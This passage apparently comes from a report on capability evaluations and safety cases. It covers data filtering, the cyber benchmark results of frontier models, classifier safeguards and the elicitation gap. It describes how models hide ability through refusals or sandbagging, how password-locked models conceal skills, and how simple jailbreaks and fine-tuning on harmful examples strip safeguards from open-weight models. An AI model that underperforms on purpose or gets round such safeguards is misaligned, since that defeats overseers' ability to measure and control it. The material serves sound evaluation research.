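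Some theorems show what transformers can't do. A transformer passes every prompt through the same number of layers, regardless of its length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that, with limited numerical precision, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, the problems that certain fixed-depth circuits can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than a related class, NC<sup>1</sup>. If so, no such transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass.

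But a chat model can write down the position of the cups after each swap and read what it wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that enough intermediate steps let transformers solve a much larger class of problems. The theorem also does not rule out a particular model handling 20 swaps, or 200. It gives no reason to think a model could not explain a step in making a weapon.

Other limits rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song used the stronger version to argue that no method can, in general, compute attention much faster than by comparing every pair of tokens. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). This also refuted the stronger version. The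 limits may still be true, but these hypotheses no longer support them. The result about the cups rests on a different assumption and is unaffected. A developer who bases a safety guarantee on an unproved assumption risks someone refuting it after the model's release.

### A privacy guarantee and 1,000 documents

Differential privacy provides a proof that connects training text to a model's outputs. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect individual records in a database. To apply it to a language model, the developer limits how far any one document can move the weights and adds random noise to each update.

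Let A be the training procedure, D the training text, and D′ the same text without one document. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

> Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Practical versions usually add a small extra term. The set S can be any set at all, including all the models that would explain a particular dangerous step in response to some prompt. The guarantee therefore covers prompts that nobody has tried, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

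With ε = 0.1, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105. If training without the document had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous model, training with it has at most a 1.105-in-a-million chance. This guarantee would be useful if a filter had missed a single document.

For several documents, the factors multiply. Removing k documents one at a time gives a factor of e<sup>kε</sup>, which is 2.7 for ten documents. At 139 documents, the upper limit on the one-in-a-million chance rises above 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. For 1,000 documents, the factor is

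> e<sup>1,000 × 0.1</sup> = e<sup>100</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup>

A subject such as medicine fills far more than 1,000 documents, so the guarantee doesn't show whether the model learned it. The developer could lower ε to 0.0001, which would keep the factor for 1,000 documents at about 1.105, but this would require much more noise. If the developer applied the method to all the training text, the same limit would hold for any 1,000 documents, so a model that provably learned almost nothing from 1,000 documents about drugs would also have learned almost nothing from 1,000 documents about table legs.

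## The view that general ability brings dangerous ability, so access must be limited

Some developers and evaluators doubt that anyone can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. They think a model good enough at programming can find weaknesses in other people's programs, and one good enough at biology can reason about dangerous viruses, whatever its developer left out of training. They conclude that a developer should assume a generally capable model has the dangerous capability, and restrict who can use it.

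Suppose the retailer removes all human medicine from its assistant's training text but keeps chemistry, biology and veterinary manuals. The assistant might still estimate a dose for a person from the dose for a large dog. On this view, the retailer should still have a separate program check every question and answer, just as it would if the assistant had been trained on every medical textbook.

This approach doesn't require an inability argument, because the developer never claims that the model can't do the dangerous task. Limiting access can be sensible policy even if general ability only sometimes brings dangerous ability. Most of the evidence from large models on how often it does comes from computer security in 2026.

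### How the Claude models improved at hacking

Security testers distinguish between finding a flaw, a mistake in a program that someone could misuse, and developing an exploit, working code that takes advantage of the flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could do both in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In a technical post published with the announcement, Anthropic attributed these skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It offered access to the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

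The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the group found a real and large jump in exploit development, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not tell how much the model had improved at finding flaws, because spending on the search surged at the same time as reported flaws rose.

Anthropic also experimented with selectively reducing this ability in its models. Opus 4.7 was the first model for which it acknowledged doing so, according to the blogger jcmunera in *Claude Opus 4.7 Drops with Built-In Cyber Safeguards*. In Anthropic's tests with safeguards off, Opus 4.7 produced working exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser in 1.2 per cent of trials, compared with 70.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description.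 Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent. Successful selective reduction could explain this pattern, but Opus 4.7 was also weaker than Mythos Preview overall.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic intentionally avoided training its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July), on cyber tasks. The table compares these two with the Mythos models, using figures from the system cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The first two columns of results come from OSS-Fuzz, a test with about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The last column gives the share of 250 Firefox trials that ended in a working exploit. Anthropic ran all these tests with safeguards off.

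| Model | Targets with a flaw found | Targets fully exploited | Firefox trials with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it fully exploited only 4 targets to Mythos 5's 13.

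### Two readings of the Opus 5 results

Leaving out cyber tasks did not stop Opus 5 from learning to find flaws. Opus 4.8 is the most useful comparison because Anthropic avoided cyber tasks with both models. Opus 5 still found a flaw in twice the share of targets that Opus 4.8 did two months earlier. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general capability, which is plausible because ordinary programming involves a lot of looking for mistakes in code.

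The omission may have worked better for exploit development, which has less in common with everyday programming. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness at offensive hacking partly to avoiding relevant training. At most, the omission kept Opus 5 behind Mythos 5. Opus 5's success rate on Firefox was still six times that of Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99, compared with 132 for Mythos 5.

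The counts of 4 and 13 are also small. If the two models were equally likely to succeed and successes were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5 per cent of the time. The Firefox results, 131 working exploits for Opus 5 and 221 for Mythos 5, are much stronger evidence of a gap.

Results from other tests differ on how much this gap matters. On a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 47.0 per cent of the challenges and Opus 5 33.7 per cent. But in findings reprinted by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended networks from the inside. Opus 5 completed an attack on one simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On another network that no model had fully defeated,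 it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, although it completed fewer steps on average.

Those networks contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. An attacker on such a network may not need exploit development, the skill at which Opus 5 was weakest. A developer who used the gap in that skill to argue that Opus 5 could not attack a company would have relied on the wrong measurement.

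### Why the releases are not a controlled experiment

A controlled experiment would compare two models that differed only in whether their training included cyber tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may also differ in size, data and amount of training. If Mythos 5 gained its skills through general improvement, as Anthropic said Mythos Preview did, then leaving out cyber tasks can't explain why Opus 5 was weaker.

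A general difference in ability could also produce the uneven pattern across the two skills. If a model's chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is 1, we can compare two models whose abilities differ by one unit. On an easy task, where θ − b is 4 for the stronger model, the stronger model succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the weaker one 95 per cent. On a hard task, where θ − b is 0 for the stronger model, the rates are 50 and 27 per cent. The weaker model seems to have a particular problem with the hard task, even though nobody removed a specific skill from it.

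The flaw-finding test may also no longer distinguish between strong models. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on it than Mythos 5 but fully exploited more targets. The near tie between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 therefore shows that Opus 5 reached a high level without cyber tasks, but it doesn't show that the two were equally good at finding flaws.

Leaving cyber tasks out of training is also a weaker precaution than filtering text. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on public web pages, and may have left in a lot of writing about computer security. The results are weak evidence of what a model would learn if its developer removed that writing too.

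According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. Three weeks earlier, when Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic had said it had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. The result strongly supports the view that general ability is enough if Anthropic again left cyber tasks out of training, but if it put them back, the result could equally show that practice makes the difference. The Opus line trailed Mythos for only about two months after the release of Opus 5.

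In the UK institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level hacking exercises and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent, gentic.news reports. The institute warned that cyber capabilities were emerging from general gains in AI. If general ability brings dangerous ability, we would expect two developers' models to reach similar scores, but both companies could also have trained for the same skills.

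The Chinese company Z.ai calls the cyber capability of its GLM-5.3 model "emergent". According to its release page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. As Z.ai expanded that training, cyber capability grew faster than the company expected, and results on exploitation tests more than doubled. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks. The unexpectedly fast gains are therefore poor evidence that cyber capability appears without such training.

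### What models learn from indirect evidence

Small experiments can provide the controlled comparison that the releases do not. In 2024 Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues removed chosen grammatical constructions from training text, trained models on what was left, and tested them on the missing constructions. One filter removed every sentence in which a phrase such as "to the cabinet" modifies the subject. To pass the test, the model had to assign a higher probability to "the keys to the cabinet are" than to "the keys to the cabinet is". The models did surprisingly well across a wide range of missing constructions. They could still learn from simpler sentences such as "the keys are rusty" that a plural subject takes a plural verb.

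Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald tried this in the same year with a rarer construction, as in "a beautiful five days", where "a" appears with a plural noun. After they removed every example, their models still learned the construction better than scrambled versions of it. When they also removed related phrases, such as "a few days", the models learned it less well. This suggests that the models had been generalising from the related phrases. A filter might therefore work better if it removed this indirect evidence too, but each extra removal takes out more ordinary language.

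Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could also recover a hidden fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance between known cities and an unnamed one, identified only by a code. No single statement revealed the city, but a model could identify it as Paris and answer further questions about it, with none of the distances in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning. In other experiments, models trained on single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased.

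Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that a model could infer dangerous knowledge from traces left in other documents after a developer had removed it from the training text. They found that this ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts. Their fine-tuning data also consisted of many clues to one answer, whereas clues in ordinary training text are scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens.

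These experiments show that removing every direct example of an ability does not guarantee that a model lacks it, but not that a model can reconstruct anything a developer removes. A model can infer the rules of grammar because they affect almost every sentence, and it can locate a city from a handful of distances. But it could not deduce the combination of a particular safe from any number of books about locks.

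This difference may explain why filtering looks promising in medicine while avoidance did so little to stop Claude models from finding flaws in code. Finding flaws depends less on recorded facts than on reasoning about code that the model can see. A weapons programme would require both facts and skills, so a developer would have to know which missing facts or skills a model could work out.

Some evidence suggests that language models can gain skills in biology without being explicitly trained for them. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 describes a test of predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, yet the strongest ones outperformed specialised protein models. However, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it is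 far from designing a dangerous virus.

Researchers could also test the limits of indirect learning by training a model only on text from before 1900. That text would contain nothing about penicillin, so they could measure how many hints the model needed to work out how penicillin kills bacteria. Filtering by publication date avoids having to define the forget domain, although a modern footnote or a misdated book could still reveal the answer.

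### One set of weights with two kinds of access

Anthropic has mainly responded by selling one model in two forms. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. Both have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards in some areas.

The cyber safeguard works in two stages. A small detector checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. A competitor could use distillation to copy some of Fable's abilities without its safeguards.

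Safeguards greatly reduce measured ability. With its safeguards relaxed, Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 98 per cent of trials. Fable 5.1 has identical weights, but according to Anthropic it performs on cyber tasks almost exactly like Opus 4.8, which produced a working exploit in 8.8 per cent of trials even without safeguards. Opus 4.8's own filters reduced its CyberGym score from 78.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent.

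A developer that sends requests to a weaker model must also return to a form of inability argument, showing that the weaker model, with any filters it has, adds little to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, but this is reassuring only if Opus 4.8 is acceptable.

The arrangement also depends on the classifiers recognising disguised attacks. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic concedes that preventing such methods completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it keeps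 traffic from its most capable models for 30 days. It can also withdraw a model, and it temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards redirected requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average includes many people who never ask about anything sensitive. A biologist would have seen redirections far more often, because Anthropic initially diverted most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic accepted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

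False alarms are hard to avoid when few users are malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 sessions in a million come from attackers, and that a classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 5 per cent of all other sessions. It would flag about 50,000 harmless sessions, roughly 500 for every attacker it catches. A developer might therefore choose to redirect suspicious requests to a weaker model, because this harms innocent users less than refusing to answer.

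Anthropic has since narrowed some of the restrictions. It expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's, partly because they let anyone look for flaws in source code. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. Security professionals can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. Companies can also use Mythos 5.1, without direct access to the model, through a product that scans their code and suggests repairs.

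The limits have also spread to cheaper models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, reports that Sonnet 5.5 was the first of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models to have the cyber safeguards. It also beat Anthropic's flagship on a programming test. This is to be expected if dangerous ability comes with general ability, because the ability of this year's most expensive model soon becomes available at a lower price. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the top of the range has also become better at finding flaws.

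Removable modules would be another way to give different users different abilities, and would not need a classifier to recognise each dangerous request.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls protects an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can leave out the classifiers and fine-tune away any refusals.

The release of GLM-5.3 illustrates this problem. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners access. According to the journalists Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen, it also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence.

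Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested those safeguards at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in its own assessment.

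Limiting access at one company therefore gives defenders time to prepare. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. This suggests a lag of about four months. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders used the time after Mythos Preview's limited release to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They see GLM-5.3 as the spread of ability that the limited release was meant to prepare for.

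Z.ai disputes that restricting access favours defenders. It argues that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced tools, and that a few companies should not control those tools. Both sides can accept that hacking ability comes with general ability and still disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has access.

If the general-ability view is right and a generally capable model recovers a dangerous ability despite filtering or deleted modules, the developer of an open-weight model has to withhold the weights, release a less capable model or accept the risk.

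### Matched training runs

The dispute is about what a frontier model would have learned without the dangerous material, so the most direct test is to train two versions, one with that material and one without it. Both would need the same design, amount of computing and general text, with harmless text replacing whatever the developer removed. In cybersecurity, the experiment should separate the effects of reading and practice, which takes four models: one trained on both security text and cyber tasks, one on only the text, one on only the tasks, and one on neither.

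Evaluators would then test all four with equal effort, including fine-tuning, and score flaw-finding and exploit development separately. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show how the gap changes with size. Supporters of filtering expect it to widen, as it did for medicine in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, while those who think general ability is enough expect it to narrow. If the gap stayed the same while general ability kept rising, leaving the material out would delay a dangerous capability without preventing it.

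Four pretraining runs at the largest scale would be extremely expensive, and a careful experiment would repeat each one to account for chance. Testing the effect of practice on cyber tasks would cost much less, because that practice comes after pretraining. A developer could complete the later training of one pretrained model twice, with and without those tasks. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but Z.ai changed much else between them. Anthropic could train the base model of Opus 5 both ways to learn whether leaving out cyber tasks had any effect.

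## Whether tests reach the best a model can do

Evaluators who compared such matched models would see only what their own prompts, tools and fine-tuning brought out. Every test of a finished model has this limit, which is separate from the problem of having too few trials.

Suppose an evaluator asks the retailer's assistant 1,000 medical questions in plain English and gets no right answers. With 95 per cent confidence, the success rate for questions asked in plain English is below 0.3 per cent. A second evaluator formats the same questions like pages from a nursing textbook, and the assistant answers 400 of them correctly. The first evaluator's figure is still accurate for plain questions, and asking another million of them would have made it more precise without revealing what the assistant could do with the textbook format.

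As in the full claim of absence, let s(e) be the success rate under method e and E the set of permitted methods. If T is the smaller set of methods that the evaluators tried, the elicitation gap is

> G = max<sub>e∈E</sub> s(e) − max<sub>e∈T</sub> s(e)

More trials improve the estimate of the second term, but they give no information about the first unless the evaluators have reason to think that one of the methods in T is nearly as good as the best in E.

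### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best a model can do. Success at a task shows that the model can do at least that much, but after a failure, a different tool, a new prompt or some fine-tuning might still bring success. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might look safe and yet pick up the missing pieces from its prompt. A model may also perform below its ability when tested. Barnett and Thiergart think these limits apply to any approach that infers ability from behaviour, however thorough the testing.

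Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people. An attacker benefits only from abilities that the attacker can elicit, so the set E need only include the methods available to a stated adversary, not every possible method. Evaluators who were better at elicitation than that adversary could then show that the adversary would fail. A developer can give evaluators an advantage by providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse and letting them fine-tune it on the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably elicit more than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a well-funded state. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations fell short of this standard.

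Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, accept that scores are lower bounds. They propose leaving a conservative safety margin, as the safety cases for cyberattacks and Anthropic's rules also do. A wide enough margin could turn a lower bound into a workable upper bound for a stated adversary. The width needed depends on how far scores fall below the model's best performance in practice, which researchers can measure by testing the same model in different ways.

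### Better tools, more attempts and more time

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, it exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

Setting the limit at 5 per cent when 20 per cent would be dangerous would not have left enough margin for the new scaffold, which multiplied the odds of success (successes per failure) by about 47. If it had the same effect on a weaker model, it would have raised a score of 1 per cent to 32 per cent. Only models that scored about 0.5 per cent or less would have stayed below 20 per cent.

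That was an unusually large jump from a weak first attempt, and evaluators now start with much better scaffolds. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that newer models may depend less on scaffolds because developers train them to work as agents, though they are very unsure of this. Scaffolds still made a difference in 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With the standard scaffold, Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any. One other model did so for two flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold.

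Scoring rules can also hide successes. ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, has 898 tasks, each built around one flaw. Mythos Preview broke in and retrieved the secret text in 226 tasks, using the intended flaw in 157 and a different route in the other 69. The lower figure is better for comparing models on a fixed skill, but 226 is the relevant figure for a claim that a model can't break into these programs.

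Evaluators must also decide how many attempts to allow and how long each may last. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

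The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on that network. It set a limit of 2.5 million when it separately estimated the longest security tasks that models can complete, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Under the lower limit, a model that needed 10 million tokens to finish a task would count as unable to do it, even though it could finish under the higher one.

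### What fine-tuning a few parameters can bring out

A prompt can fail to bring out an ability that a small change to the weights would reveal. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how small that change can be by fine-tuning only a limited number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and one fine-tuned in full.

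Those few parameters can't have held much new knowledge. If each takes 16 bits to store, 100 of them hold at most 200 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. Most of what the model needed for the task must already have been in the other weights. But "up to half" describes the most favourable cases, and other tasks needed more.

*Bits That Count* (2026) uses the same idea to separate eliciting an ability from teaching one, which evaluators have had trouble telling apart. It measures how much information a model gains from training, counting only information that also helps on new examples. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large share of its best performance, whereas teaching a new ability produced a different pattern.

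Evaluators can use this to check whether the assistant already knew medicine. If they fine-tune it on a handful of medical questions and its score on new ones rises sharply, it probably did, and its earlier failures were weak evidence about its ability. If the score rises slowly and only with a lot of medical text, the assistant is probably learning the subject for the first time. The check requires suitable examples, though, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can fine-tune a model to reveal a skill that no human has, such as finding a type of software flaw that people haven't discovered.

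### Knowledge behind refusals

Safety training creates another gap between test results and the best a model can do, because refusals hide what the model knows. Bowen and colleagues measured knowledge and willingness to answer separately in four then-leading commercial models. They tested knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related chemistry, which the models almost never refused to answer. They tested willingness by having GPT-4o rewrite such questions as open requests and keeping the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. The figures are approximate.

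| Model | Right answers to multiple-choice questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

An evaluator who sent only the open requests would have put o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same class, although o1 had far more knowledge. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights or found a way around the refusals. With 39 requests, 10 to 15 per cent is four to six answers, so small differences in compliance mean little. Bowen and colleagues present the numbers to illustrate their method, not to judge the models.

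Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, removed the safeguards and measured what changed. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on biology questions related to weapons. One way they removed the safeguards was to fine-tune the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

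> effective capability = accuracy × compliance

and the safety gap as the increase in this figure when the safeguards go. Larger models answered more questions correctly, and removing the safeguards raised compliance dramatically without erasing the knowledge. The gap therefore grew with size. If removal raises compliance from 10 to 90 per cent and leaves accuracy alone, for example, the gap is 0.8 times the accuracy, which comes to 0.32 for a model with 40 per cent accuracy and 0.64 for one with 80.

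The formula is rough. A model that guessed at random among four options and complied with every request would score 0.25 without any relevant knowledge. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different kinds of question, so multiplying them doesn't give the chance of a correct answer to a dangerous request. The trend with size is more informative than any single score. Testing with the safeguards on measures the danger of a small model with little knowledge almost correctly, but it can miss most of a large model's knowledge.

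A developer can close this part of the gap more easily than the other parts, because it has the weights and can test a version trained only to be helpful. In early 2025, few companies reported results both with and without safeguards, according to Bowen and colleagues. Meta had described some tests as "without guardrails" even though the models kept refusing. Practice has since improved. Anthropic ran its 2026 tests of exploit development with safeguards off, and the UK institute did the same in its hardest network test.

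### Benchmarks that proved too easy

Even when testers elicit a model's abilities well, the result can mislead if the test is so easy that a strong model and a much stronger one score about the same. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues wrote that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's abilities when Anthropic released it in April. Anthropic had instead asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software.

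Models with similar scores can still differ in capability, which weakens a developer's argument that a new model adds little danger because it scores about the same as one already on sale. Some sceptics compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in this way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why the models had looked alike. Both scored close to the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, which left little room for a difference to show. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

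The UK institute's results changed in the same way. In May it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18 per cent of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety claim has to name the exact version tested, because two versions sold under the same name may differ.

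ExploitBench, one of the harder benchmarks, was new in the spring, and by September OpenAI was reporting a perfect score on it for GPT-6 Astra, according to SecurityWeek. Some tests still leave room for higher scores. One is FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, on which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
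|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The zeros in the bottom row are therefore a poor guide to how close the models are to solving elite challenges, and they don't establish that GPT-6 Astra lacks elite ability.

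Forecasts of progress have also quickly become outdated. Help Net Security reports that in November 2025 the UK institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed the new projection. If a developer's current model can handle tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous ones, two doublings would use up that margin. That would take 16 months at the first rate but just over nine at the second, so a retest scheduled using the November estimate could come months too late.

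### The Zero Energy network

The clearest case of a test that became outdated quickly is Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest simulated network. Unlike earlier networks, which contained a weak route for the model to discover, it followed many recommended defensive practices and had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

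GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected the network to hold for much longer.

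The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the beginning. The result therefore doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company. In that set-up, though, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its true success rate above 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The error weakens any claim about how the models would do against a correctly configured network, but it isn't evidence that they would fail.

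The results depended heavily on how long the models were allowed to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Hardly any attacker targeting a company's network would stop to save a few hundred dollars. With a five-hour limit, the institute would have recorded 12 failures for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a one-day limit, it would have recorded failures in at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs.

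GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on every attempt also gave little warning of what came next. A count of complete successes leaves out partial progress. Counting completed steps, as the institute did for The Last Ones, would show some of it. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that even partial progress gives reliable warning, because the early signs may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability.

### Blind searches for known abilities

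Past jumps show that evaluators have sometimes missed a great deal, but they don't show how often a good team misses something today. Researchers could measure this by putting known abilities into models and checking whether evaluators find them.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt or supplying the opening words of an answer worked fairly well, but directly steering the network's internal activity was ineffective. These results support fine-tuning a model before concluding that it lacks an ability. However, evaluators of a new model don't know in advance which abilities are hidden, as these researchers did.

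In a blind trial, one team would prepare a set of models, some with a harmless but unusual ability and some without. A second team would search them with a fixed budget and a list of possible abilities, then say which models had which. The hit rate is the share of the placed abilities that the second team finds. The set must include models without the ability because fine-tuning might teach it to them, and the second team would then report abilities that weren't there before.

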